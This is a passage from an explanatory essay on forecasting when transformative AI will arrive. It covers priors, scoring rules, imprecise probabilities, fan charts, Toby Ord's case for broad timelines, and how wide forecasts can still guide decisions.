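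On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the midpoint between two and eight years is four years, and each end is a factor of two away. Making the range two and a half times as wide on this scale raises that factor to 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The new range runs from about eight months to 23 years, or from autumn 2027 to 2049. The early end moves by little more than a year and the late end by almost fifteen. A practised forecaster may need to widen the range less, but the late end should still move much further than the early end.

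### Leaving room for "later" and "never"

A few percentiles can summarize a forecast, but a *cumulative curve* shows all of it by giving the probability that the event will have happened by each date. The chance by 2031 is the curve's height at that date, and the median is the date at which the curve reaches 50%. The curve never falls, because an event that has happened by 2031 has also happened by 2036.

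If a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that a milestone will never arrive, her cumulative probability curve levels off at 85%. She then has a median but no 90th percentile, and she should say so instead of inventing a date. Many surveys and computer programs force the probabilities to add up to 100% by some final year, which moves the probability of "never" to earlier dates. A forecaster can avoid this by giving "after 2100 or never" its own probability.

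### Ranges based on past errors

Forecasters can also set a range from their past errors, without judging their own confidence. Suppose an organisation has made 20 forecasts of the same kind, all made equally far ahead. It divides each actual value by its forecast and sorts the 20 ratios. If the next forecast is no different from the others, its ratio is equally likely to land in any of the 21 gaps below, between and above the old ones. Seventeen of these gaps lie between the second-lowest and second-highest ratios, so the next ratio has a 17/21, or 81%, chance of falling between those two. If they are 0.6 and 2.5, a new forecast of 100 has an 81% interval of about 60 to 250.

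This method would have helped in an experiment by Thomas Brown that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe. Brown gave people extensive historical data with each question, such as eight years of consumer prices, but 42% of the true values still fell outside their 98% ranges. On 11 of the 14 questions, a range from the historical minimum to the historical maximum would have contained the true value.

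AI forecasters have too few past errors to use them to set a range for the 2030s. If each error is expressed as the ratio of the actual value to the forecast, at least nine past ratios are needed for the range from lowest to highest to have an 80% chance of containing the next one. Nine ten-year forecasts that don't overlap would take 90 years. For technologies with long records of falling costs, Farmer and Lafond's formula avoids this problem by calculating long-range errors from yearly changes, but it assumes that the trend behind those changes persists.

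### A starting estimate from past failures

Before she looks at benchmarks or chips, a forecaster needs a starting estimate. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, and begin by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next trial is

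1/(n + 2).

This is the share of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI. He counted from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which gave 64 years of failure by the end of 2020. The chance of success in 2021 was then 1/66, and the chance of failure in every year up to 2036 was

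65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%.

This rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it would also have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year chance to 99%.

Davidson therefore replaced the initial 50% with a much lower probability of success in the first trial. If that probability is 1/N, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n) in the version he prefers. To choose N, he looked at how long other ambitious projects had taken, including 11 major scientific and technological goals that took a median of 75 years to achieve. He chose 300 as his central value and considered anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable. With N at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to 4%.

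Counting each year as one trial treats 1960 and 2020 as equally productive, although far more people and computers were working on AI in 2020. Davidson also counted each 1% increase in total research effort as a trial, which gave 8%. Counting each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI systems gave 15%. If that computing power grows 4.5-fold in a year, the year contains about 150 trials. He then combined the three versions and gave an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible. His final estimate for 2036 was 8%, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives the rest of the curve, which reaches 10% in about 2044 and is still below 50% in 2100.

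Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the AI of the time was so far from AGI. The omission now probably makes them too low. His estimate is still a useful starting point, because it lets a forecaster calculate how strong the other evidence must be to justify a different probability. To move from 8% to 50% for AGI by 2036, a forecaster must think that recent progress was about 11.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't.

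With N at 300, 70 years of failure to build AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, so pointing to those failures does little to justify a very low probability for the next decade. Such a probability has to come mostly from a belief that AGI was always likely to take centuries.

### A mixture of three futures

A forecaster who can't choose between trajectories can make a forecast for each, weight the forecasts and add them up. In this example, which uses invented numbers, she thinks AI progress may accelerate, continue steadily or slow down, and she estimates when a milestone would arrive in each case.

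| Trajectory | Weight | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2031 | By the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 0.3 | 50% | 85% | 95% |
| Steady trend | 0.4 | 10% | 50% | 85% |
| Slowdown | 0.3 | 1% | 8% | 30% |
| Mixture | 1.0 | 19% | 48% | 72% |

For 2031, the calculation is

0.3 × 85% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.3 × 8% = 48%.

Her median is therefore early in 2032. Her 10th percentile is before the end of 2028, and her 90th is after 2036, though these numbers don't determine exactly when. The remaining 28% of her probability covers later dates and "never", and about three-quarters of that comes from the slowdown.

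The mixture also tells her in advance how to change her mind. Suppose the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2028. Acceleration gave this only a 50% chance, the steady trend gave it 90% and the slowdown 99%. She multiplies each weight by the matching chance and divides by the total:

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.99) = 19%.

If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2028, the forecaster's weight on acceleration falls from 30% to 19%, and her weight on a slowdown rises to 37%. Her probability of arrival by 2036 falls only from 72% to 65%, so calling the milestone unlikely before 2036 would be an overreaction. If it still has not arrived by the end of 2031, the evidence is stronger, and her weight on a slowdown rises to 53%. Her probability of arrival in the following five years is then 45%.

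The weights have the largest proportional effect on the early dates. If she moves 0.15 of weight from the slowdown to acceleration, her probability for 2028 rises by about two-fifths, from 19% to 27%, while her probability for 2036 rises by one-eighth, from 72% to 81%. Her three trajectories also have to cover everything she considers possible. A war that destroyed chip factories might delay the milestone by more than her slowdown assumes, and the mixture includes that only if she has allowed for it in one of the rows.

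### When a confident forecast scores worse than an even spread

A forecast can be vague without being accurate. *Scoring rules* measure how much a forecaster gains from confidence when she is right and loses when she is wrong. The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. It is always zero or less, and closer to zero is better. Like the Brier score, it rewards honest forecasts.

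Suppose an event will happen in one of twelve years. One forecaster puts 40% on each of two years and 2% on each of the other ten. Another has no idea which year it will be and gives each a probability of 1/12.

| | Narrow forecast | Even forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens in a favourite year | ln 0.40 = −0.92 | ln(1/12) = −2.48 |
| Event happens in any other year | ln 0.02 = −3.91 | ln(1/12) = −2.48 |

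If the favourite years are right with probability q, the narrow forecast does better on average when

−0.92q − 3.91(1 − q) > −2.48,

which requires q to be more than about 48%. The forecaster who chose the two years claimed to be 80% sure of them. She can therefore be quite overconfident and still beat someone who knows nothing. But in Soll and Klayman's experiment, 80% intervals contained the truth only 39% of the time when people named both ends at once. At that rate she would average −2.74 and lose to the even forecast. At the 57% that people achieved with separate questions, she would average −2.20 and win.

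She would do better still if she knew her own accuracy. If the outcome falls in one of her two years 57% of the time, her best forecast puts 28.5% on each of them and 4.3% on each of the others, and its average log score is −2.07.

A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens gets a log score of minus infinity, which no later success can make up for. This is a practical reason to keep some probability on "never" and on next year. For dates, the log score also ignores how close a miss was. An alternative is to compare the cumulative probability for each year with whether the event has happened by then, and add up the squared errors, so that lower scores are better. Suppose the narrow forecast favours the fifth and sixth years. If the event happens in the seventh, the narrow forecast scores 1.04 and the even one 1.01. If it happens in the twelfth, they score 5.44 and 3.51.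 This measure is often more sensible for planning, because a forecast that is one year off usually does less harm than one that is six years off.

### One probability or a range of them?

All the methods described so far produce a single probability distribution. Critics object that this is more exact than anyone's knowledge of AI. A forecaster who says 48% for 2031 doesn't really have grounds for preferring that to 45% or 55%. A single number also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin she has tested thousands of times and to one she has never seen.

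Philosophers and statisticians have proposed *imprecise probabilities* as an alternative. The forecaster keeps every distribution that her evidence doesn't rule out and reports the lowest and highest probability among them. In the mixture above, suppose she gives a weight of 0.4 to the steady trend but would accept any weight from 0.15 to 0.45 on acceleration, with the rest on the slowdown. Her forecast becomes 12–27% by 2028, 36–59% by 2031 and 62–81% by 2036. Readers can see from these ranges that much of the result depends on weights she had little basis for choosing.

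The main objection to imprecise probabilities is that they may not tell people what to do. The philosopher Adam Elga argued this in 2010 with a pair of bets, adapted here to the forecast for 2031. The first bet pays $12 if the milestone has not arrived by then and costs $10 if it has. The second pays $12 if it has arrived and costs $10 if it hasn't. At a probability of 59%, the first bet loses about $1 on average. At 36%, the second loses about $2. A forecaster whose range is 36–59% may therefore refuse both bets because each could be unfavourable, although taking both would earn her $2 whatever happened. Someone with a single probability would always accept at least one. Defenders can reply that she should consider the bets together, but that doesn't help if she has to decide on the first before she hears about the second.

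Ranges are also hard to score. A forecaster who says "between 0 and 100%" can't be wrong, and anyone designing a scoring rule that rewards narrower ranges has to decide how large the reward should be.

The objection to single distributions is weaker than it looks, because the forecaster responds differently to evidence about the two coins. If each lands heads three times in a row, her probability of heads on the next toss stays at 50% for the tested coin but rises to 80% for the unfamiliar one under Laplace's rule. A forecaster can therefore convey how firm her probability is by saying what would change it and by how much, as in the mixture example for the end of 2028. For most purposes, it seems best to publish one distribution that others can score, along with the range that other reasonable weights would give.

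### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, uses separate scales for a probability and the strength of the evidence for it. The probability scale gives words for *likelihood* fixed numerical meanings.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
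| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The other scale is for *confidence* and runs from very low to very high. It depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. The IPCC tells its authors not to treat it as a probability. In its 2013 report, for instance, the panel considered how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. It called warming of less than 1°C extremely unlikely, with high confidence, and more than 6°C very unlikely, with medium confidence.

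Forecasts of AI would be clearer if they rated both likelihood and confidence. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 almost exactly matches "about as likely as not". Its confidence rating would have to be low, since much of the evidence comes from one company and the experts disagree sharply. A meteorologist might also call rain tomorrow about as likely as not, but with high confidence, and someone who hears only "50%" can't tell the two cases apart.

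The IPCC's likelihood terms overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both likely and very likely, and an author who writes "likely" may mean anything above two-thirds. In experiments by David Budescu and colleagues, readers of IPCC sentences took "very likely" to mean considerably less than 90%. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared beside the words. AI forecasters who adopt the IPCC's terms should therefore give the probabilities too.

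### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecasts as *fan charts* in 1996. A fan chart shows past inflation as a line that widens into shaded bands from the present onward, which makes clear that the central path is not a promise. In the version the Bank used for many years, the darkest band in the middle had a 30% chance of containing the outcome at any given date. The whole fan had a 90% chance, and the chart left the other 10% blank.

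The Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, recommended eliminating the fan charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, added little to what the Bank could say more directly, and attracted little public attention. City AM's *Bank of England commits to 'once in a generation' reform* (2024) notes that the fans had also become wider and wider. Bernanke wanted the Bank to publish scenarios alongside its main forecast to show what it would do if the economy turned out differently.

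Bernanke mainly criticised the foundations of the fan charts, not the accuracy of their probabilities. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, tested the charts against what happened and found the inflation fans relatively well calibrated and the economic growth fans less so. They shared Bernanke's doubts about the foundations because the charts combined past forecast errors with the judgement of the Bank's committee without distinguishing the two, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a wide fan reflected a poor record or a new worry.

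The Bank of England has since moved towards scenarios. Its November 2025 report added detailed scenarios to the central projection (Bank of England, *Opening remarks November 2025*, 2025). In April 2026, the Bank was so unsure about the effects of the Iran war that it replaced its single forecast with three scenarios (Reuters, 2026). In the mildest, the rise in energy prices was short-lived and inflation peaked at a little over 3.5%. The Bank has also begun to publicly examine its past mistakes in its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026).

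AI forecasters have even more reason to use scenarios, because AI progress might either accelerate or stall, while a fan that spreads out from one central path implies that the future is most likely to be near the middle. But each scenario needs a probability. Without probabilities, a forecaster who describes a fast, a medium and a slow path can't be shown to be wrong, because almost any outcome will resemble one of them.

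## When is "no idea" the honest answer?

A forecaster can state her uncertainty exactly and still leave listeners thinking that she has no idea. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, thinks those listeners may have understood her quite well. He explains why in *Broad Timelines*, an essay Forethought published in March 2026. In this field, "timelines" are forecasts of when AI will transform the world, and Ord argues that most people's should be broad rather than short or long.

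### Ord's argument for broad timelines

Ord begins with disagreement among well-informed people. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI would almost certainly resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2030, and possibly by 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil's median estimate for when remote work would be fully automated was 2045. Ord doesn't think either side is ignoring the evidence, because both have moved their dates earlier. Before ChatGPT, people with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within thirty years, but many now expect it in ten or twenty.

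Ord then argues that an expert can keep a narrow range only if she believes that other experts, as clever and well informed as she is, almost never judge the question better than she does. He points out that an equal would do so half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody is in a good position to assess all their evidence and rules of thumb.

Many experts are also unsure, including some whom the public associates with a particular year. Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of TED-AI. It peaks in 2028, with a 27% chance of TED-AI by then, and has a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050.

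Ord's own forecast for transformative AI is broader still. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He gives about a one-in-five chance that it arrives in the next five years. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports that in July Ord still had the same median and could not rule out arrival within nine months.

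### Why "four years" is a worse summary

When Ord wrote his essay, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the AI's arrival was four years away. That figure leaves out the 10% chance he gave to arrival within a year and the 10% chance he gave to a wait of more than 25 years. Ord imagines a policymaker who finally understands this distribution and replies that Kokotajlo has no idea, since the AI might arrive next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord thinks this is a much better summary, and one that fits his own forecast too. He adds that most people treat a named year as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. If nothing happens in 2027, he expects some of them to dismiss everyone who mentioned that year.

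Single numbers can also make people with the same beliefs seem to disagree. Someone worried about the dangers of AI may stress that it could transform the world within a few years, while someone more conservative says that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Ord's distribution supports both statements.

Kokotajlo gave 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to all later years. If those probabilities are right, his average log score is −1.33, compared with −1.39 for someone who gave each of the four periods 25%. By this rough measure, his forecast would be only slightly more informative about the timing than equal probabilities.

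Ord concedes that "no idea" understates the information in the distribution. Someone with no idea might spread her probability evenly over the next hundred years, which would give an 11% chance of arrival by January 2037. Kokotajlo gave a 76% chance by the same date. One sentence can convey most of his forecast: a 10% chance of arrival within a year, a 50% chance within four years, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. When there is room for that sentence, it is better than "four years" or "no idea".

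### Do the experts disagree about the same event?

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "timelines" to mean different things. Amodei and Erdil, for example, were describing different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six possible meanings, including the development of a particular capability, its effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of every human being.

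Ord's own threshold is not much clearer. His three examples are AI that could take over from humanity, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. On the website LessWrong, one commenter on Forethought's essay found it plausible that the ability to take over would come years after the other two. Another replied that the gap would be short because AI systems able to do so much work would also speed up AI research enormously. If the first commenter is right, ambiguity about which event Ord is forecasting adds to the width of his interval, but a gap of a few years can explain only a small part of its 97 years.

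Experts also disagree when they forecast the same event. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil forecast when AI would be able to replace people in 99% of existing fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, although their distributions overlapped a good deal. By March 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later and Erdil had moved his earlier.

The disagreement continued in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, while the AI Futures Project thought it likely. Their views were much closer than Amodei's and Erdil's, but they still differed despite having a clear definition.

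### How much should experts defer to one another?

AI experts use much of the same data and know many of the same people, so their forecasts are less independent than they may appear. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among people who constantly say so. Published forecasts can also anchor later ones. If each new forecaster starts from the last published median and adjusts it slightly, the forecasts will converge even without new evidence.

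Experts read the same papers and talk to one another, which is a good reason to distrust their agreement, but Ord's argument rests on their disagreement. If they still can't agree, an outsider has little hope of settling the matter by reading those papers. The experts' shared assumptions may also be wrong, and the truth could then lie outside all their forecasts, so a planner may need a wider range than theirs.

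Some experts also have better records than others, so treating them all as equals wastes information. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress most over the 18 months to October 2026 and that AI experts had done better. Suppose one expert gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2031 and another gives it 10%. Equal weights produce 35%. If the first expert's record makes her view three times as likely to be right, the result is

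0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%.

A better record therefore shifts the combined forecast but doesn't remove the uncertainty. The first expert would need 95% of the weight to bring the combined forecast within three points of her own, and 18 months of short-range predictions can't justify that much weight on a question about 2031 or 2036.

An expert may also have examined the other side's arguments and found them weak. In a comment on Forethought's essay, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with its apparent thesis but said that deferring to other experts did not change his forecast much. He gave perhaps a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. When he does allow for other people's views, his distribution becomes somewhat wider and its median later. His probability of very early automation also rises, presumably because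 some of those people expect it even sooner than he does.

Greenblatt usually publishes figures close to his own unadjusted view, to avoid what he calls deference cascades. If a second forecaster with no evidence of her own adopts his numbers, an outsider who polls both counts Greenblatt's opinion twice. Ord's advice can cause this problem if everyone follows it in public. Forecasters would do better to publish two figures, one based on their own evidence and one that also takes other people's into account.

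Another commenter thought Ord should have narrowed his range at least as far as Eli Lifland's, but Lifland's range was also wide. In August 2026, his 80% interval for the Automated Coder, a lower threshold than Ord's, ran from 2027 to 2070.

### Are the experts themselves unsure?

Ord supports this premise with other forecasts besides Kokotajlo's. In 2023, Epoch AI collected leading estimates for transformative AI, and Forethought notes that each had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. In the surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecasts had 80% intervals running from years to centuries.

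The surveys are weaker evidence of individual uncertainty than they look, because a thousand confident people who contradict one another could also produce a wide combined curve. Using the curve this way counts their disagreement a second time. But about half the spread in the LEAP experts' forecasts came from the experts' own uncertainty, so individuals do seem quite unsure, though less so than the combined curves suggest.

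A few experts are confident, as Amodei's "almost certainly" shows. Some may also give wide ranges to protect their reputations. But most people's ranges are too narrow, so excessive caution is probably less common than overconfidence.

### Can new evidence narrow the range?

Within about two weeks of Ord's March essay, the AI Futures Project had moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier. In November, the whole group narrowed its forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher in response to METR's report.

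Ord's argument allows this. A forecaster should narrow her distribution if evidence favours some dates over others, and keep it broad only if the evidence doesn't. But she can't count on new evidence to narrow it. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty about the Automated Coder milestone. The project replied that on average it should, but that uncertainty could easily grow, particularly if the milestone came to seem further away.

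An invented example shows how both can be true. A forecaster gives an 80% chance that progress will continue, in which case a milestone is 3 years away, and a 20% chance that it will stall, in which case the milestone is 23 years away. The standard deviation of her forecast is

20 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 8 years.

Next year she will probably see good results and raise the 80% to 95%, which reduces the standard deviation from 8 years to 4.4. But there is a one in three chance that she will see poor results and lower it to 50%, which increases the standard deviation to 10 years. On average her variance falls from 64 to 46, even though poor results would leave her less certain than before.

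A forecaster may also become more confident just before a surprise. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that better models and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR's estimate surprised them. Earlier, the average Metaculus forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Anyone who had given a narrow range around 50 years would have had to abandon it.

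Before November, Ord had given a 10% chance to arrival within three years. Someone who shared his forecast should raise it to 35%, the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI before 2028, only if they think the new evidence is about five times as likely if such AI is that close as if it isn't. Tadepalli's point that METR studied only AI research is a reason to doubt that the evidence is that strong. The AI Futures Project's forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, whereas Ord warns against forecasting what could happen instead of what will.

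Mowshowitz thinks it is a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no significant chance, but he worries that some people have begun to expect it. He suspects that many of them reacted so strongly to METR's report because they had ignored what the companies were already saying about their own pace.

### Why ignorance does not fix a distribution

When the evidence doesn't settle the date, a forecaster who treats all the possibilities as equally likely will get different answers depending on how they describe those possibilities. Philosophers call the rule of treating them as equally likely the principle of indifference.

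Suppose a milestone is 12 doublings of AI's time horizon away. A forecaster knows only that the doubling time will be constant and between 4 and 12 months, so the milestone is between 4 and 12 years away. If she treats every doubling time in that range as equally likely, the median doubling time is 8 months, which puts the milestone 8 years away.

She could just as easily think in doublings per year. A doubling time of 4 months means three doublings a year, and one of 12 months means one. If she treats every rate in that range as equally likely, the middle value is two doublings a year, and 12 doublings take 6 years.

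| | Every doubling time equally likely | Every speed equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 8 years | 6 years |
| Chance within 5 years | 12.5% | 30% |
| Chance within 8 years | 50% | 75% |
| Chance within 10 years | 75% | 90% |

The difference arises because equal steps in doubling time are not equal steps in speed. Doubling times from 8 to 12 months make up half the range of doubling times, but the matching speeds, from 1 to 1.5 doublings a year, make up only a quarter of the range of speeds. The forecaster knows the same things in both columns, yet the chance she gives to arrival within five years more than doubles when she changes the unit.

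She could avoid this conflict by giving equal probability to equal ratios, so that a doubling time between 4 and 6 months is as likely as one between 8 and 12. She then gets the same median, just under 7 years, whether she uses doubling times or speeds. But she still has to choose the limits. If she allows doubling times of up to 24 months, the median becomes almost 10 years.

Forecasters face the same difficulty in practice. Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 ranged from 4% to 15%, depending on what he counted as one attempt to build it.

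Ord's argument therefore supports a broad distribution, but it doesn't favour a median of 2038 over one of 2033. Wiblin reports that Ord has separate reasons for expecting a fairly long wait. These include the limits on spending, the concentration of recent gains in mathematics and programming, the unknown number of layers of ability that remain after the current benchmarks, and the possibility that AGI may need new ideas as well as larger models. A critic could dispute all of these reasons and still accept that the distribution should be broad.

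### Should forecasters give a number at all?

If the number depends so heavily on arbitrary choices, perhaps it is better not to give one. Narayanan and Kapoor take this position on the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They do not object to such estimates as an academic exercise, or as a help to companies making private decisions, but they think governments should not base policy on them.

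Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers use the frequency of similar events, such as accidents among drivers in the same city. Scientists can sometimes use a theory. They have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, for instance, and know enough physics to estimate how often a catastrophic one should occur. Without either, forecasters must rely on their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting figures on extinction as guesses. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero. The two figures differ by a factor of at least 100.

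Past accuracy doesn't show which forecasters to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. A judge would need around a hundred million settled questions with the log score, or around a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of showing that the first forecaster is better. So someone could greatly exaggerate very small risks without their track record ever showing it.

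They also argue on political grounds that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the release of AI models would therefore have to explain the probability behind its decision. They accept that this puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they don't examine whether forecasters might be underestimating the risk.

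Hickman (2024) argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unprecedented events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. According to a forum's automatic summary, one of her reasons was accountability, since probabilities let people see who predicts AI progress accurately over time. Hickman disclosed that she worked at Metaculus, a company with an obvious interest in such probabilities.

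Forecasts made only in words are rarely specific enough to be shown wrong. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that while co-writing that scenario he had to weigh vague statements, which are more likely to be true, against specific ones, which give people something to examine even when they are unlikely. Because Cotra had published percentiles, she could see by early March 2026 that her January forecast of time horizons looked far too low. If she had predicted only "rapid progress", she would have counted the same result as a success. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but its author had to work out what the company meant before anyone could show that the prediction was false.

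Numbers can be misunderstood too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would reserve that word for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They think experts are turning vague fears into exact-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But the example also supports using numbers, because if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have discovered how much she and her critics disagreed.

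The case for giving numbers is stronger for AI capabilities than for extinction. Even Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of benchmark results and economic effects are achievable and meaningful, and that a good record on such questions is evidence of skill. Most of the relevant probabilities are also large enough to test. If one forecaster says 30% whenever the true chance is 10%, and another says 10%, 34 independent questions are enough to give the second a 95% chance of a better Brier score. Experts also disagree less about capabilities. Kokotajlo's 76% for TED-AI by January 2037 is about four times the 20% that the LEAP panel's answers imply for AGI by 2039, and part of that gap comes from differing definitions.

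Forecast probabilities are still judgements, and even an exact probability is of little use if the event is poorly chosen. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it hardly mattered for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger of AI but sympathises with their standards of evidence. She compares science to a court, which excludes even informative rumours because people have biases and conflicts of interest. She expects that governments that relaxed those standards would be more likely to ban vaccines than to make sensible rules for AI. But she worries that consensus could take too long to form. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how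 much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and scientists took about eighty more years to reach a consensus. There may not be that much time with AI, though she thinks researchers might still agree enough to support serious technical standards.

A person can therefore reasonably base her own plans on a probability that she could not use to justify a law. In both cases, she should publish the number with the evidence and method behind it, as Narayanan and Kapoor also ask forecasters to do.

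### Telling an honest "no idea" from an evasive one

"No idea" is honest when the speaker has examined the evidence and can explain why it doesn't settle the question. Tadepalli, for example, finds it plausible that a lack of data will hold AI back outside AI research, but says he hasn't thought about it nearly enough to join the debate. His uncertainty concerns one specific step, and readers know what he would need to study to reduce it.

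Someone who says "no idea" should also be willing to name the event and give rough chances of it happening by two or three dates. Suppose a minister refuses to give any probability that AI will transform the economy before 2040, but approves a twenty-year plan that would fail if it did. The minister is then relying on a forecast that nobody else can examine.

Uncertainty should lower confidence in every view, including the reassuring ones. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to the blogger titotal, argues that "extreme uncertainty" should imply a real chance of AGI within our lifetimes. It also criticises titotal for focusing on the few people who overreact to AI progress and saying little about the many who do almost nothing. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly objected that if extinction forecasts are as unreliable as the two believe, it is hard to see how they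 can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

Ord expects some ministers to choose whichever date suits them once they hear that experts can't rule it out. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't, because the experts also consider that outcome credible. The mayor doesn't know whether the volcano will erupt, but he acts as if the chance were close to zero.

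Someone who honestly says "no idea" can also say what would change her mind, and she checks whether it has happened before giving the same answer again. If she said it in March 2026 and repeated it in December without considering METR's report, she would be answering out of habit.

Whether "no idea" is honest also depends on the question. Almost anyone can truthfully say it about the year TED-AI will arrive, but it is much harder to say truthfully about whether TED-AI could arrive within ten years. Ord gives somewhat less than even odds of transformative AI by 2036, Kokotajlo's March forecast gave about a three in four chance of TED-AI, and the LEAP panel's answers imply less than a one in five chance of its version of AGI. Someone who takes all three seriously may not know which to prefer, but does know that the chance is close to neither zero nor certainty.

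## How can so wide a forecast guide decisions?

For some decisions, the disagreement between forecasters doesn't matter. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and prevents a loss of $100 million if transformative AI arrives by 2036, but achieves nothing otherwise. It is worth buying if the chance of arrival is above 5%. Kokotajlo's March forecast is about 75%, Ord's is somewhat below 50%, and the LEAP panel's answers imply less than 20%, though these are for slightly different events. All three are almost certainly above 5%. If the precaution cost $30 million, the threshold would be 30%, so people who trust the panel should refuse it and people who trust Kokotajlo or Ord should still buy it. A planner only needs to know whether the probability is above the threshold, which is often much easier than estimating the probability itself.

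Most planners have a harder problem, because they have to choose among many precautions, and how well each one works depends on what the world is like when the AI arrives.

### What scenarios show that a distribution does not

A *scenario* is a story about how the future might unfold. Planners usually write several that differ in a few important ways. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, organises five scenarios around two unknowns. One is whether progress stays gradual or automated AI research makes it fast. The other is whether one actor dominates development or several compete.

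The Centre for Future Generations narrowed 25 factors to nine that were as independent of one another as possible, such as whether AI can speed up AI research threefold. Its staff treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible futures. They discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and sorted the rest into about ten groups. They then revised these with the help of 20 outside experts, ending up with five scenarios with two endings each.

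| Scenario | Progress | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual | Data and investment run short, and smaller, cheaper models spread |
| Big AI | Gradual | A few companies control capable AI agents |
| Diplomacy | Fast at first | A major incident slows development |
| Arms Race | Fast | The United States and China back rival projects |
| Take-off | Fast | Automated research leads to superintelligence |

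In Plateau, a fictional company bets on one enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors leave, and people adapt to useful but limited AI. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival publishes a similar model that anyone can download. By December 2027, outsiders have removed that model's safeguards, and hackers are using it to attack retailers and local governments. A forecaster asked only when TED-AI will arrive would treat the two endings as the same future, because neither includes it by 2029, but a cybersecurity minister would want to prepare for them very differently.

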